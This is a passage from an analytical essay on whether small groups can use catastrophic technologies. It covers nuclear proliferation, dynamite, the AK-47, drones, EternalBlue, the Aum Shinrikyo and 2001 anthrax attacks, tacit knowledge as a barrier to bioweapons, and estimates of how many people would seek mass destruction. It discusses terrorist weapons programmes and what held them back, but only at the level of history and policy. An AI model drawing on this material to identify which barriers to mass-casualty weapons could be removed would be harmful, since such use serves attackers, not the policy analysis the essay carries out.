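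Four of McNamara's eight candidates got the bomb, only two of them by the date he gave. The four that did not were rich countries with advanced industries. Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer and not on his list, built weapons. If technical ability had decided which countries built them, the four rich countries would have done so and Pakistan and North Korea would not.

### How much was physics and how much was policy?

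Robichaud argues that few states have nuclear weapons because most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge. Together with the nine nuclear-armed states, that makes about 33 states that could have the bomb, of which 24, or 73 percent, have not built it.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reaches a similar view from the history of the gas centrifuge. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing overtook what a centrifuge requires. More than a dozen countries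 had developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Where technical failure did stop a programme, as in Libya and possibly Iraq, Kemp blames the state's inability to run a research and development project.

Robichaud gives four reasons for the restraint:

- The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions.
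- After India's test in 1974, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed on which items needed international safeguards.
- States that cheated risked sanctions or attack, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.
- A norm against acquiring the bomb took hold, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 now has 191 signatories.

A year after the Indian test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since.

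Robichaud and Kemp disagree about export controls. Robichaud thinks they made building a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive, and held up surprisingly well, even against Khan. Kemp thinks the existing controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, and that half-century-old restrictions on technology cannot hold for ever. Their positions are partly compatible, because controls that cannot stop a programme can still delay it. A ten-year delay gives allies time to offer a security guarantee and a new government time to abandon the programme.

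The 73 percent figure probably overstates what policy achieved. Some of those 24 states may never have wanted a bomb and would have done without one even without a treaty. Others may have the ability only because the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s through its Atoms for Peace programme. Even so, most of the restraint among capable states looks political.

A terrorist cell has no alliance to lose and no trade to sanction, and people in the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, do not care about norms. Technical difficulty stops them, because only states have been able to build the plants that produce fissile material, and policy helps by guarding that material. Kemp's finding that technical barriers no longer hold back governments does not apply to small groups.

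The physics of nuclear weapons also made it possible to control them. Enrichment plants and reactors are large enough for inspectors to visit and air forces to bomb, and the material is rare enough to count. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where people could make a bomb from common items such as batteries and glass, no agency could track all the materials. Bostrom calls it luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, and the history supports him in that governments had some success controlling the bomb because of these physical constraints.

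The political barrier is now under strain. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) reported that a few states had refused to compromise on their security strategies at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's latest review conference, which closed on 22 May 2026. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran twice since June 2025 to stop it getting a bomb. Experts interviewed for *How Trump Made the World Go Nuclear*, an article in The American Conservative, which opposes the war, think the attacks have made an Iranian bomb more likely.

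Calls for a nuclear bomb in Iran have moved from the hardline fringe into Friday sermons and street rallies, according to *Союзник Путіна виходить з-під контролю*, a summary of New York Times reporting by the Ukrainian news site TSN. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whose religious edict had forbidden nuclear weapons, died in the war in February 2026. Iran has had much of the necessary technology for years, so if it does build a weapon, it will be because its leaders now want one, as Kemp's account would predict.

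### Dynamite and the theory of open innovation

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin has the best-known theory of why some weapons reach terrorists. She presents it in her book *Power to the People* and outlines it in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*. In a closed technological revolution, scientific or military elites can restrict a new technology because it is expensive, difficult and secret, as nuclear weapons and radar were. In an open revolution, the public can buy the technology, adapt it and find new uses for it.

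Cronin thinks the late 19th century was an open period, most of the 20th was closed, and the digital age is open again. She argues that a small group can now mobilise people for violence, strike at a distance and coordinate complex systems, all of which once took a national army.

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite as a safer explosive for civil engineering. He tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to regulate something that railways and mines depended on. Armies had little use for it because it was too unstable for long-range artillery, so revolutionaries and anarchists did most of the experimenting with it as a weapon. Members of the People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, used it to assassinate Tsar Alexander II in 1881.

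The strongest evidence that supply mattered comes from a database that Cronin compiled for the book. The vast majority of its 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to the military analyst T. X. Hammes in his review, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020).

The finding is suggestive, but 150 miles is a large radius. A circle that size covers about 70,700 square miles, nearly nine-tenths of the area of Great Britain, so a few dozen factories could cover most of industrial Europe. Manufacturers also built their plants near the mines, railways and cities where their customers were, and anarchists and their targets lived in those places too. To isolate the effect of supply, one would need to know what share of the population lived within 150 miles of a factory. If 90 percent did, the finding would be very weak evidence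 that supply mattered.

Cronin's comparison between Europe and the United States has a similar weakness. According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite attacks in Europe in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, while bombings continued in the less regulated United States until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. He puts the number of American bombings by anarchists and unionists at 216 between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year, but he also cites a newspaper report that Chicago alone was having one a month by 1908. The smaller figure must leave out many bombings by other people, so the comparison depends on which attacks one counts. Regulation may well have helped, but Europe and America differed in many other ways.

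### The Kalashnikov and Cronin's critics

The AK-47 began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and kept it secret, and Stalin would not let the North Koreans have it during the Korean War. Boyd Brown, who teaches criminal justice, describes what happened next in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of Cronin's book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). The rifle came to the world's attention in 1956, when a newspaper photograph showed an insurgent holding one during the Hungarian uprising. Khrushchev then used it to win allies and as a kind of currency, since the rouble was worth nothing abroad. Factories opened in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany, while Yugoslavia copied the design without permission.

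At first, nobody outside the Soviet state could buy the AK-47. It spread because the Soviet government chose to give it away, which fits awkwardly with the idea that open innovation arms small groups. By the 1960s, the designs of both the rifle and the bomb were within reach of many countries, but the superpowers handed out rifles and tried to keep nuclear weapons from their allies. A political decision can therefore open up a technology that has been closed for a decade.

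Cronin says that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. That looks too high, since the Global Burden of Disease study put deaths from all firearms outside war at about 251,000 in 2016. She also cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950, and suggests that the rifle was an important cause, though not the only one. The dates are another reason for caution, because the improvement starts in 1950, six years before the rifle appeared outside the Soviet army. Decolonisation and superpower support for rebels also overlap with the later period.

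The political scientist Deborah Avant asked why Cronin's book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other weapons. She called this a quibble, but it is more serious, because a study of the two weapons that spread furthest cannot show which of their features made them spread unless it also looks at similar weapons that did not. Cronin replied that she was explaining two exceptional cases, not sampling all lethal technologies, and that the book does discuss several explosives and firearms that failed to catch on, which are the comparisons the theory most needs.

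Avant's larger objection was that Cronin treats states as the source of order and non-state groups as the source of violence, although new technology also helps governments do harm. Low cost, ease of use and other features that attract terrorists to a tool also make it valuable to everyone else, so regulation could easily suppress good uses. Cronin answered that she was asking how non-state actors innovate, and that the book does describe brutal acts by states, including the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising. This is a fair defence of the book's scope. But Cronin also wants states to regulate these technologies more, so she has to consider what governments would do with the added power.

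Jennifer Spindel, also a political scientist, thought that the book's attention to jihadists distracted from its more general insights, and Cronin accepted this. Spindel also doubted that digital tools make recruitment as easy as it seems. In one of the book's own examples, an Islamic State recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. At that rate a recruiter could handle very few people at once, so the difficulty of mobilising people may still limit small groups even when weapons are easy to get.

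### Commercial drones

Small drones match the theory better. Companies developed them for hobbyists and photographers, and militants adapted them. Hammes describes how Islamic State used cheap commercial drones and homemade ones against Iraqi forces in 2017. In one 24-hour period it flew 70 missions and almost stopped Iraqi troops from moving. The troops could only fire small arms at the drones, to little effect.

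Between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to set off four army ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of munitions. Nearly all the destructive energy came from the munitions themselves. Like the September 11 hijackers, the attackers could do so much damage because they exploited something others had built and failed to protect.

Governments then adopted drones on a scale that no militant group could match. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as it had bought in 2024. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024.

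On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. By either count, cheap drones destroyed bombers worth many millions of dollars each. But a national intelligence service took about a year and a half to prepare the operation.

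Drone makers can track their products after sale, a form of control that Nobel never had. The Chinese company DJI sold drones that reported their location to the manufacturer at every launch, which was one reason the US military stopped using them in 2017. A company with this information could in principle disable its drones or report their owners. This would work only against people who buy finished drones. Students at the University of Virginia used a 3D printer to make a drone in about thirty hours for less than $2,500, with an ordinary phone to guide it.

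### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Software is the easiest weapon to copy, and only secrecy kept EternalBlue from spreading. EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to run commands on someone else's computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it to attack a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, but many computers still lacked it a month later, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other NSA tools.

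WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines without anybody opening an attachment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, and the health department later estimated that it cost the service £92 million. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

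NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread through company networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It soon spread beyond Ukraine, costing the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million and even reaching the Russian oil company Rosneft. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of its intelligence agency, the GRU, over this and other attacks.

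White House officials put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who reported that figure in *Wired* in 2018, gave a range of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry. Both totals are rough because listed companies reported their losses to shareholders, but nobody collected the losses of everyone else.

If the six officers had been solely responsible for NotPetya, the damage would come to about $1.7 billion each. That is a great deal of damage for so few people, although they built on earlier work by the NSA. It is still far below Bostrom's economic threshold, which is a halving of world output for more than a decade. World GDP was about $81 trillion in 2017, so NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was 0.012 percent of it. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 4,000 NotPetyas a year for more than a decade. A study of English hospital records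 after WannaCry found no rise in deaths.

The case supports Bostrom's claim about secrecy more strongly than anything in the nuclear record, because one of the best-protected agencies in the world lost control of a weapon and foreign attackers were using it within a month. However, the governments that investigated the two most damaging attacks using the weapon attributed them to states. Small criminal groups had the same access and did far less harm.

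### What spread did less harm

The weapons that spread among small groups were mostly cheap, easy to copy and commercially useful. The EternalBlue exploit had no commercial use, but the software it attacked was in offices everywhere, which helped the attackers just as much. The harm from each attack stayed far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The dynamite bomb that exploded on Wall Street in 1920 killed at least 30 people, and it would take 40 million bombs with a death toll of 30 to reach that threshold.

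Of the five technologies, only nuclear weapons could kill about 1.2 billion people and devastate civilisation, and they stayed with states. SIPRI counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles. To reach that toll, each would have to kill about 123,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for the two bombs of 1945. Many warheads have the same targets, which would lower the toll, but famine after a nuclear war would raise it.

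This pattern may be more than a coincidence. A product that sells in large numbers has to be safe enough for a miner or a hobbyist to handle, and no customer has a peaceful need to destroy a city. Governments also try hardest to control the technologies they fear most. If these reasons explain the pattern, it might also hold for future inventions, and Bostrom's black ball would be less likely than his urn metaphor implies.

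This pattern depends, however, on the useful technology being different from the dangerous one. Dynamite was both, but a single stick could do only limited damage. Enriching uranium for reactors is nearly the same process as enriching it for bombs, and governments have relied on the size and cost of the plants to limit its spread. A technology as useful as dynamite, as easy to copy as EternalBlue and far more destructive than either would have none of these protections. Some people fear that advanced AI models will be like this, and the same worry applies to parts of biology.

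Five famous cases are not enough to rule out such a technology. Biological and chemical weapons are a harder test than any of them, because they need nothing as rare as plutonium and several small groups have tried to use them.

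## Why small groups have failed with biological and chemical weapons

The two best-known biological or chemical attacks by people not acting on a government's orders are the nerve gas attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001. Together they killed about 25 people. The cult had more money and recruits than most terrorist groups, and it wanted to kill on a huge scale. Scholars of these cases mostly blame the low death tolls on a shortage of tacit knowledge and the difficulty of running a scientific project in secret.

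The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, distinguish three kinds:

- Unwritten know-how, which people could put on paper but have not, because they are unable or unwilling or it is too much trouble.
- Bodily skill, which a person gains only by practice, usually beside someone who already has it.
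- Collective knowledge, which arises when specialists from different fields work together for a long time.

Even routine experiments can require manual skill that takes time to learn. Amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one such experiment was using a pipette, a hand tool for moving tiny amounts of liquid. The more experienced among them said it had taken them weeks to learn.

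A group with money can buy equipment and published papers, and it may recruit someone who already has the hands-on skill. Collective knowledge is much harder to get in secret, because it depends on many specialists talking freely to one another.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who renamed himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. One of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and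 won almost no votes.

Most of the public evidence about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His team interviewed former cult leaders, some on death row. Japanese investigators had paid more attention to the chemical programme because it had killed people.

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult worked mainly on two agents, a toxin and anthrax, and released what it had made near targets that included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. One fell into a vat of what should have been deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult probably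 never had a dangerous organism, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

The cult's chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The judges survived, but seven other people died. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252, according to the count quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). An earlier count put the injured at just under 3,800.

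About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out Aum's attacks, and the sarin killed 20 people, fewer than two per attacker. The September 11 attacks killed about 157 people per hijacker. Aum also spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, while the official American inquiry estimated that the September 11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000.

The toll in Tokyo could have been much higher. The cult had built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin, but an accident had closed it the previous summer. The cult's leaders also rushed the attack because they had learned that the police were about to raid them. Danzig's team concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

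### Why the money and recruits were not enough

Danzig attributed the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes partly to tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained chemist can follow the recipe. The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained on viruses and had little experience with bacteria, which the biological programme depended on.

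Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. Asahara's inner circle did most of the important work itself, which kept the programme hidden but cut it off from people who might have had more expertise. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because it feared investigators could trace a purchase after an attack.

Poor management also set back the cult's weapons work. Asahara gave money and authority to people with bad scientific judgement, who exaggerated their progress to please him. The cult also searched Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Bleek says the people trying to buy weapons for the cult had short attention spans and little interest in technical problems.

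The police also helped to stop the programme, almost by accident. In 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid to follow, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities and did not resume serious biological work until 1992. Otherwise the police were slow. In 1993 they collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, but did not test them until after the subway attack. No Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

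Some of these problems would affect any secret group, and others were peculiar to Aum. A group with a competent bacteriologist and a leader who listened to bad news might have done better, although a cult that was looking for an earthquake machine was less likely to attract such a scientist. The summary of Danzig's study, which Wittes reprints, notes that the cult kept trying after repeated failures and accidents, and concludes that failed attempts by other groups may be "less a source of comfort than a warning".

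### The anthrax letters, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. At least 22 people fell ill, and five died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

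If the FBI was right, Ivins had advantages that Aum's biologists lacked. He had worked with anthrax for decades, had a government laboratory, and did not need to recruit or trust anyone. He killed five people with a biological weapon, while Aum, a cult of thousands, had killed no one with one. An insider may therefore be more dangerous than a much larger group of outsiders, and laboratory security may matter more than the spread of equipment to amateurs.

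The death toll from the 2001 anthrax letters is a poor guide to what a skilled insider could do. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

In 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission, a Malaysian recruit with an American biology degree spent several months trying to produce anthrax for al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The American invasion that autumn ended the work, and there is no public evidence that he had made a usable weapon. Islamic State, which held whole cities for several years, got further with chemical weapons. United Nations investigators found that it had used mustard gas in Syria in 2015, but its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs.

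Some scientists find this record reassuring. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports discussions with 46 participants, nearly all from Swiss academic research. Most thought the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and some noted that the 2001 letters were the only large misuse of research so far, although many of the tools had been available for years. At least some worried more about governments. Only about a quarter of the participants worked on viruses or bacteria, and those who worked with dangerous organisms were among the most aware of the problem.

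### State programmes also disappointed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that governments mostly did not do far better than Aum, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the main obstacle. In her view, developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. She studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum's, and interviewed veterans of the two largest.

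In an earlier article of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the success or failure of weapons programmes to factors that are hard to see from outside, such as how managers organise the work and whether scientists can share what they learn. Secret programmes suffer most because secrecy limits this sharing. Small programmes face the same problems as large ones but have fewer people to solve them.

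The Soviet programme is the hardest test of her thesis because it lasted for decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Jefferson and colleagues describe a Soviet project to make existing agents harder to treat. The scientists eventually succeeded with one bacterium, after an early version had lost the quality that made it dangerous, but a more ambitious goal for four others proved too difficult. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a weapon without the accumulated experience of the people who make it.

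Even a programme that disappoints its sponsors can be extremely dangerous. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, more than twice as many as Aum's sarin and the 2001 letters combined. Soviet generals wanted weapons they could store for years and use predictably in a war. A terrorist might settle for much less, so some of what held back the Soviet programme would not hold back a small group. But the group would still have to get a dangerous agent to work at all, which Aum never managed.

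### Five "myths" about synthetic biology

By the 2000s many officials and scientists thought that these barriers were about to fall. Synthetic biology, a field whose founders wanted to make living things as easy to engineer as machines, seemed likely to put dangerous skills within reach of amateurs. Jefferson and colleagues spent years attending the field's scientific and policy meetings, and in 2014 they identified five "myths" in the discussion:

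- Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill, which makes biology easier for terrorists to exploit.
- The growth of do-it-yourself biology could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment.
- Cheaper made-to-order DNA will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous organisms.
- Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill very large numbers of people.

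The paper does not call these claims false, and it accepts that some threat exists. It criticizes people for presenting speculation about the future as a description of the present. Professional laboratories were still struggling with the kind of engineering that terrorists were supposedly about to do in a garage. Participants at a workshop its authors held compared the field to aviation, where manufacturers build aircraft from standard parts by systematic methods, but this does not let members of the public build an airliner and fly it.

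Researchers followed some of the undergraduate teams that enter an annual international competition to engineer living cells. They found that the teams relied heavily on experienced staff and split into specialists because they did not have time to teach one another. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks. The teams had bright students, good equipment and willing teachers, and a secret group cannot count on any of these.

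The argument about cost has held up less well. The paper noted that the price of made-to-order genes had stayed at around 30 cents per base pair since 2008, and gave reasons why it might not fall much further. Companies have since sold them for under 10 cents. The larger point still holds, because the paper treats obtaining the DNA as only the start of a long process.

Their case against the fifth myth is the weakest. They list three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents on people: Aum's, the 2001 letters, and a 1984 attack in Oregon, in which followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars to keep voters away from a local election. They describe all three as small events meant to cause panic and disruption rather than mass death. This is true of the Oregon attack, which made 751 people ill and killed none, and perhaps of the letters. But Aum wanted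 to hasten the end of the world, and its biological attacks were small because they failed, so their toll is not evidence of the cult's aims.

### Would the record still hold if the work became easier?

If attacks have been rare and feeble because the technology was hard to use, the record is a good guide to future attacks only while the technology stays hard to use. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, writing with a colleague in 2009, saw making biology easier to use as the main purpose of synthetic biology. They called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and therefore on one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

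Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find biology easier to use if synthetic biology succeeds in turning it into ordinary engineering, but that if craft skill remains essential, both the danger and the promise that attracted the funding are smaller.

We can conclude very little from the number of past failures. If each serious attempt had a 50 percent chance of causing mass casualties, three attempts would still all fail one time in eight. Only Aum clearly intended mass death, so there has been one real trial. The reasons for the failures are much better evidence, and they show how difficult the work was at the time.

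The difficulty of making these weapons also deters groups from trying. After his biological programme failed repeatedly, Asahara came to believe that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. He was almost certainly wrong about the motive, but other groups may have seen the same obstacles and stayed with guns and explosives. If the weapons became easier to make, more groups would probably try, and a larger share of them would succeed.

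The organisational problems might shrink too. Secrecy hampered Aum because the group needed many skills and could not safely recruit the people who had them. If better tools, including AI, allowed one person to do the work of a team, that person would have no colleagues to deceive him or inform on him. The organisational obstacles Ouagrham-Gormley describes would still hinder groups, but not someone working alone. Each part of the process would have to become easier, though, since failure at any one step would leave the attacker without a weapon.

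Neither side has shown how much tacit knowledge a beginner still needs to do modern biology. This cannot be inferred from case histories from the 1990s or from a trend in the price of DNA.

### The forecasts and the bet

People who expected a large attack have so far been wrong about the timing. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists, most notoriously Graham Allison of Harvard, predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. None came. In 2008 an American commission judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, calls this a "dire prediction" and traces it to the standard account of the threat, which emphasizes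 simpler methods and widely available organisms. He had often given that account in his own lectures, though with a warning about tacit knowledge.

A forecast of slightly better than even odds can be wrong once without being a bad forecast. Several errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters considered what a skilled person could do with the technology and paid too little attention to who would try to use it.

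The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker on a million casualties from "bioterror or bioerror" by 2020 is hard to score. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, in Hennessy's View, quotes Rees's book to show that he first staked $1,000 on the idea in 2002, when his wording required a million deaths. *A science wager predicted COVID*, in Mind Matters, quotes an essay with Pinker in which Rees calls himself a non-expert and says that some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did. On the betting site, Rees wrote that he feared "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists. Pinker replied that people overestimate the chance of any disaster they can easily imagine.

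The outcome of the bet depended on the origin of COVID-19, so Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on a rule for settling it, which Ridley describes in *Wuhan wager*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Ridley checked the list that December and found that none had. Yet Rees told him that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explains that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, while scientists should keep revising their beliefs as evidence comes in.

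The evidence on COVID-19's origin remains in dispute. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of the group that WHO appointed to investigate it write that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin. The group's report of June 2025 did not rule out a leak, because China had not supplied all the information the group requested. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, considers a leak "pretty close to certain", according to OutKick's *COVID Lab Leak 'Pretty Close To Certain,' Linked To Creation Of Lockdowns*.

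The terrorism half of Rees's forecast did not come true, whatever the origin of COVID-19. If the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, it came from a well-funded institute whose professional virologists had the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked and did not want to hurt anyone.

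## How many people would want to cause mass destruction

The argument that one invention could let a few people destroy civilisation assumes that somebody would always be willing to use it. Aum Shinrikyo was willing to kill on a huge scale, but one cult is little evidence of how many other people are. Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual is about 8,000 people. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) claim only "at least a handful". They reason that, among 8 billion people, severe depression, delusion and private belief systems will almost certainly lead a few to decide to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight, the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has done a count that could show which is closer.

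### Who would press a doomsday button?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to publish as Phil Torres, asks who would press a button that kills everyone. In Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016), a person who wants human extinction must both accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most terrorists meet neither condition. Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone who lived there. Governments also usually want to survive.

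Torres's lists include four types of people. They also include machine superintelligence and, in a later version, hostile extraterrestrials, but there are no examples of either. Most of the examples below come from *Agential Risks* and from *who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises Torres's later work.

| Type | Why they might want everyone dead | Example | What happened |
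|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | The world must end before a better one can begin | James Ellison, leader of an American militia | He hoped that a race war would hasten the return of Christ, but never started one |
| Radical environmentalists | Nature would be better off without people | James Lee, who wanted people to stop having children | He took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010, and police shot him dead |
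| Moral extremists | If nobody exists, nobody suffers | The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 | He killed only himself |
| People with private grievances | Hatred or revenge | Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine High School killers | They killed 13 people in 1999; Harris had written of wanting to kill mankind |

Harris fits best, since he wanted to kill as many people as he could and then killed himself. Ellison wanted a war followed by something better. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, and that Harris would have pressed one that killed everyone, but these are guesses, since both men are dead.

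Torres found no notable sect that combined suicide with a wish to kill everyone. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, believing they would board an alien spacecraft, but they harmed nobody else. It is unclear whether even Aum wanted to kill everyone. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then rebuild the world, but ordinary members may not have known what their leader intended.

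Kallenborn and Ackerman explain why groups that want to kill everyone should be rarer than individuals who do. One person can want everybody dead out of private despair, but members of a group have to share a belief that calls for it, and few ideologies do. They cite RISE, a small American group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with its own members. RISE collapsed in 1972 after recruits went to the authorities.

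The button test leaves out people who would settle for less than extinction, such as someone who aims to devastate civilisation and hopes to survive. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore sorts people by whether they want to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilisation, set off a global war or cause extinction. Kaczynski belongs in the second group because he wanted to end industrial society, not the human species. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if it meant that millions would die. He never attacked anyone, and people who say such things greatly outnumber those who act on them.

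### Attention or deaths?

For decades, most specialists thought that terrorists did not want to kill very large numbers of people. The best-known advocate of this view was Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His most famous sentence was that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted in Miller, *Catastrophe Update*). In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (1975) argued that terrorists gained power by spreading fear, and that almost any act involving the word "nuclear" would spread it. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) added that mass casualties could alienate the population whose support terrorists needed, so hoaxes and minor incidents were more likely than a bomb.

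This described the terrorism of the time well. According to Brookings' *Notes on the Future of Terrorism*, attacks that killed ten or more people were unusual, and those that killed a hundred or more were exceptionally rare. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that Jenkins still believed large-scale killing would not serve a political agenda, although he thought tougher resistance from governments might make some groups more violent.

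In the 1990s Jenkins's former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman argued that religious terrorists would kill on a larger scale than nationalists had. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, did not fit that argument, because the bomber's grievance was against the American government. After the September 11 attacks, which did fit, Jenkins revised his own maxim, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism*, a 2006 chapter, that many terrorists now want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

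He gave several reasons for the change. Long conflicts had made groups more brutal, squeamish members had left, and the public had become so used to terrorism that it took more deaths to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political programmes. He thought jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary, though even they argued about whether killing Muslim bystanders was acceptable.

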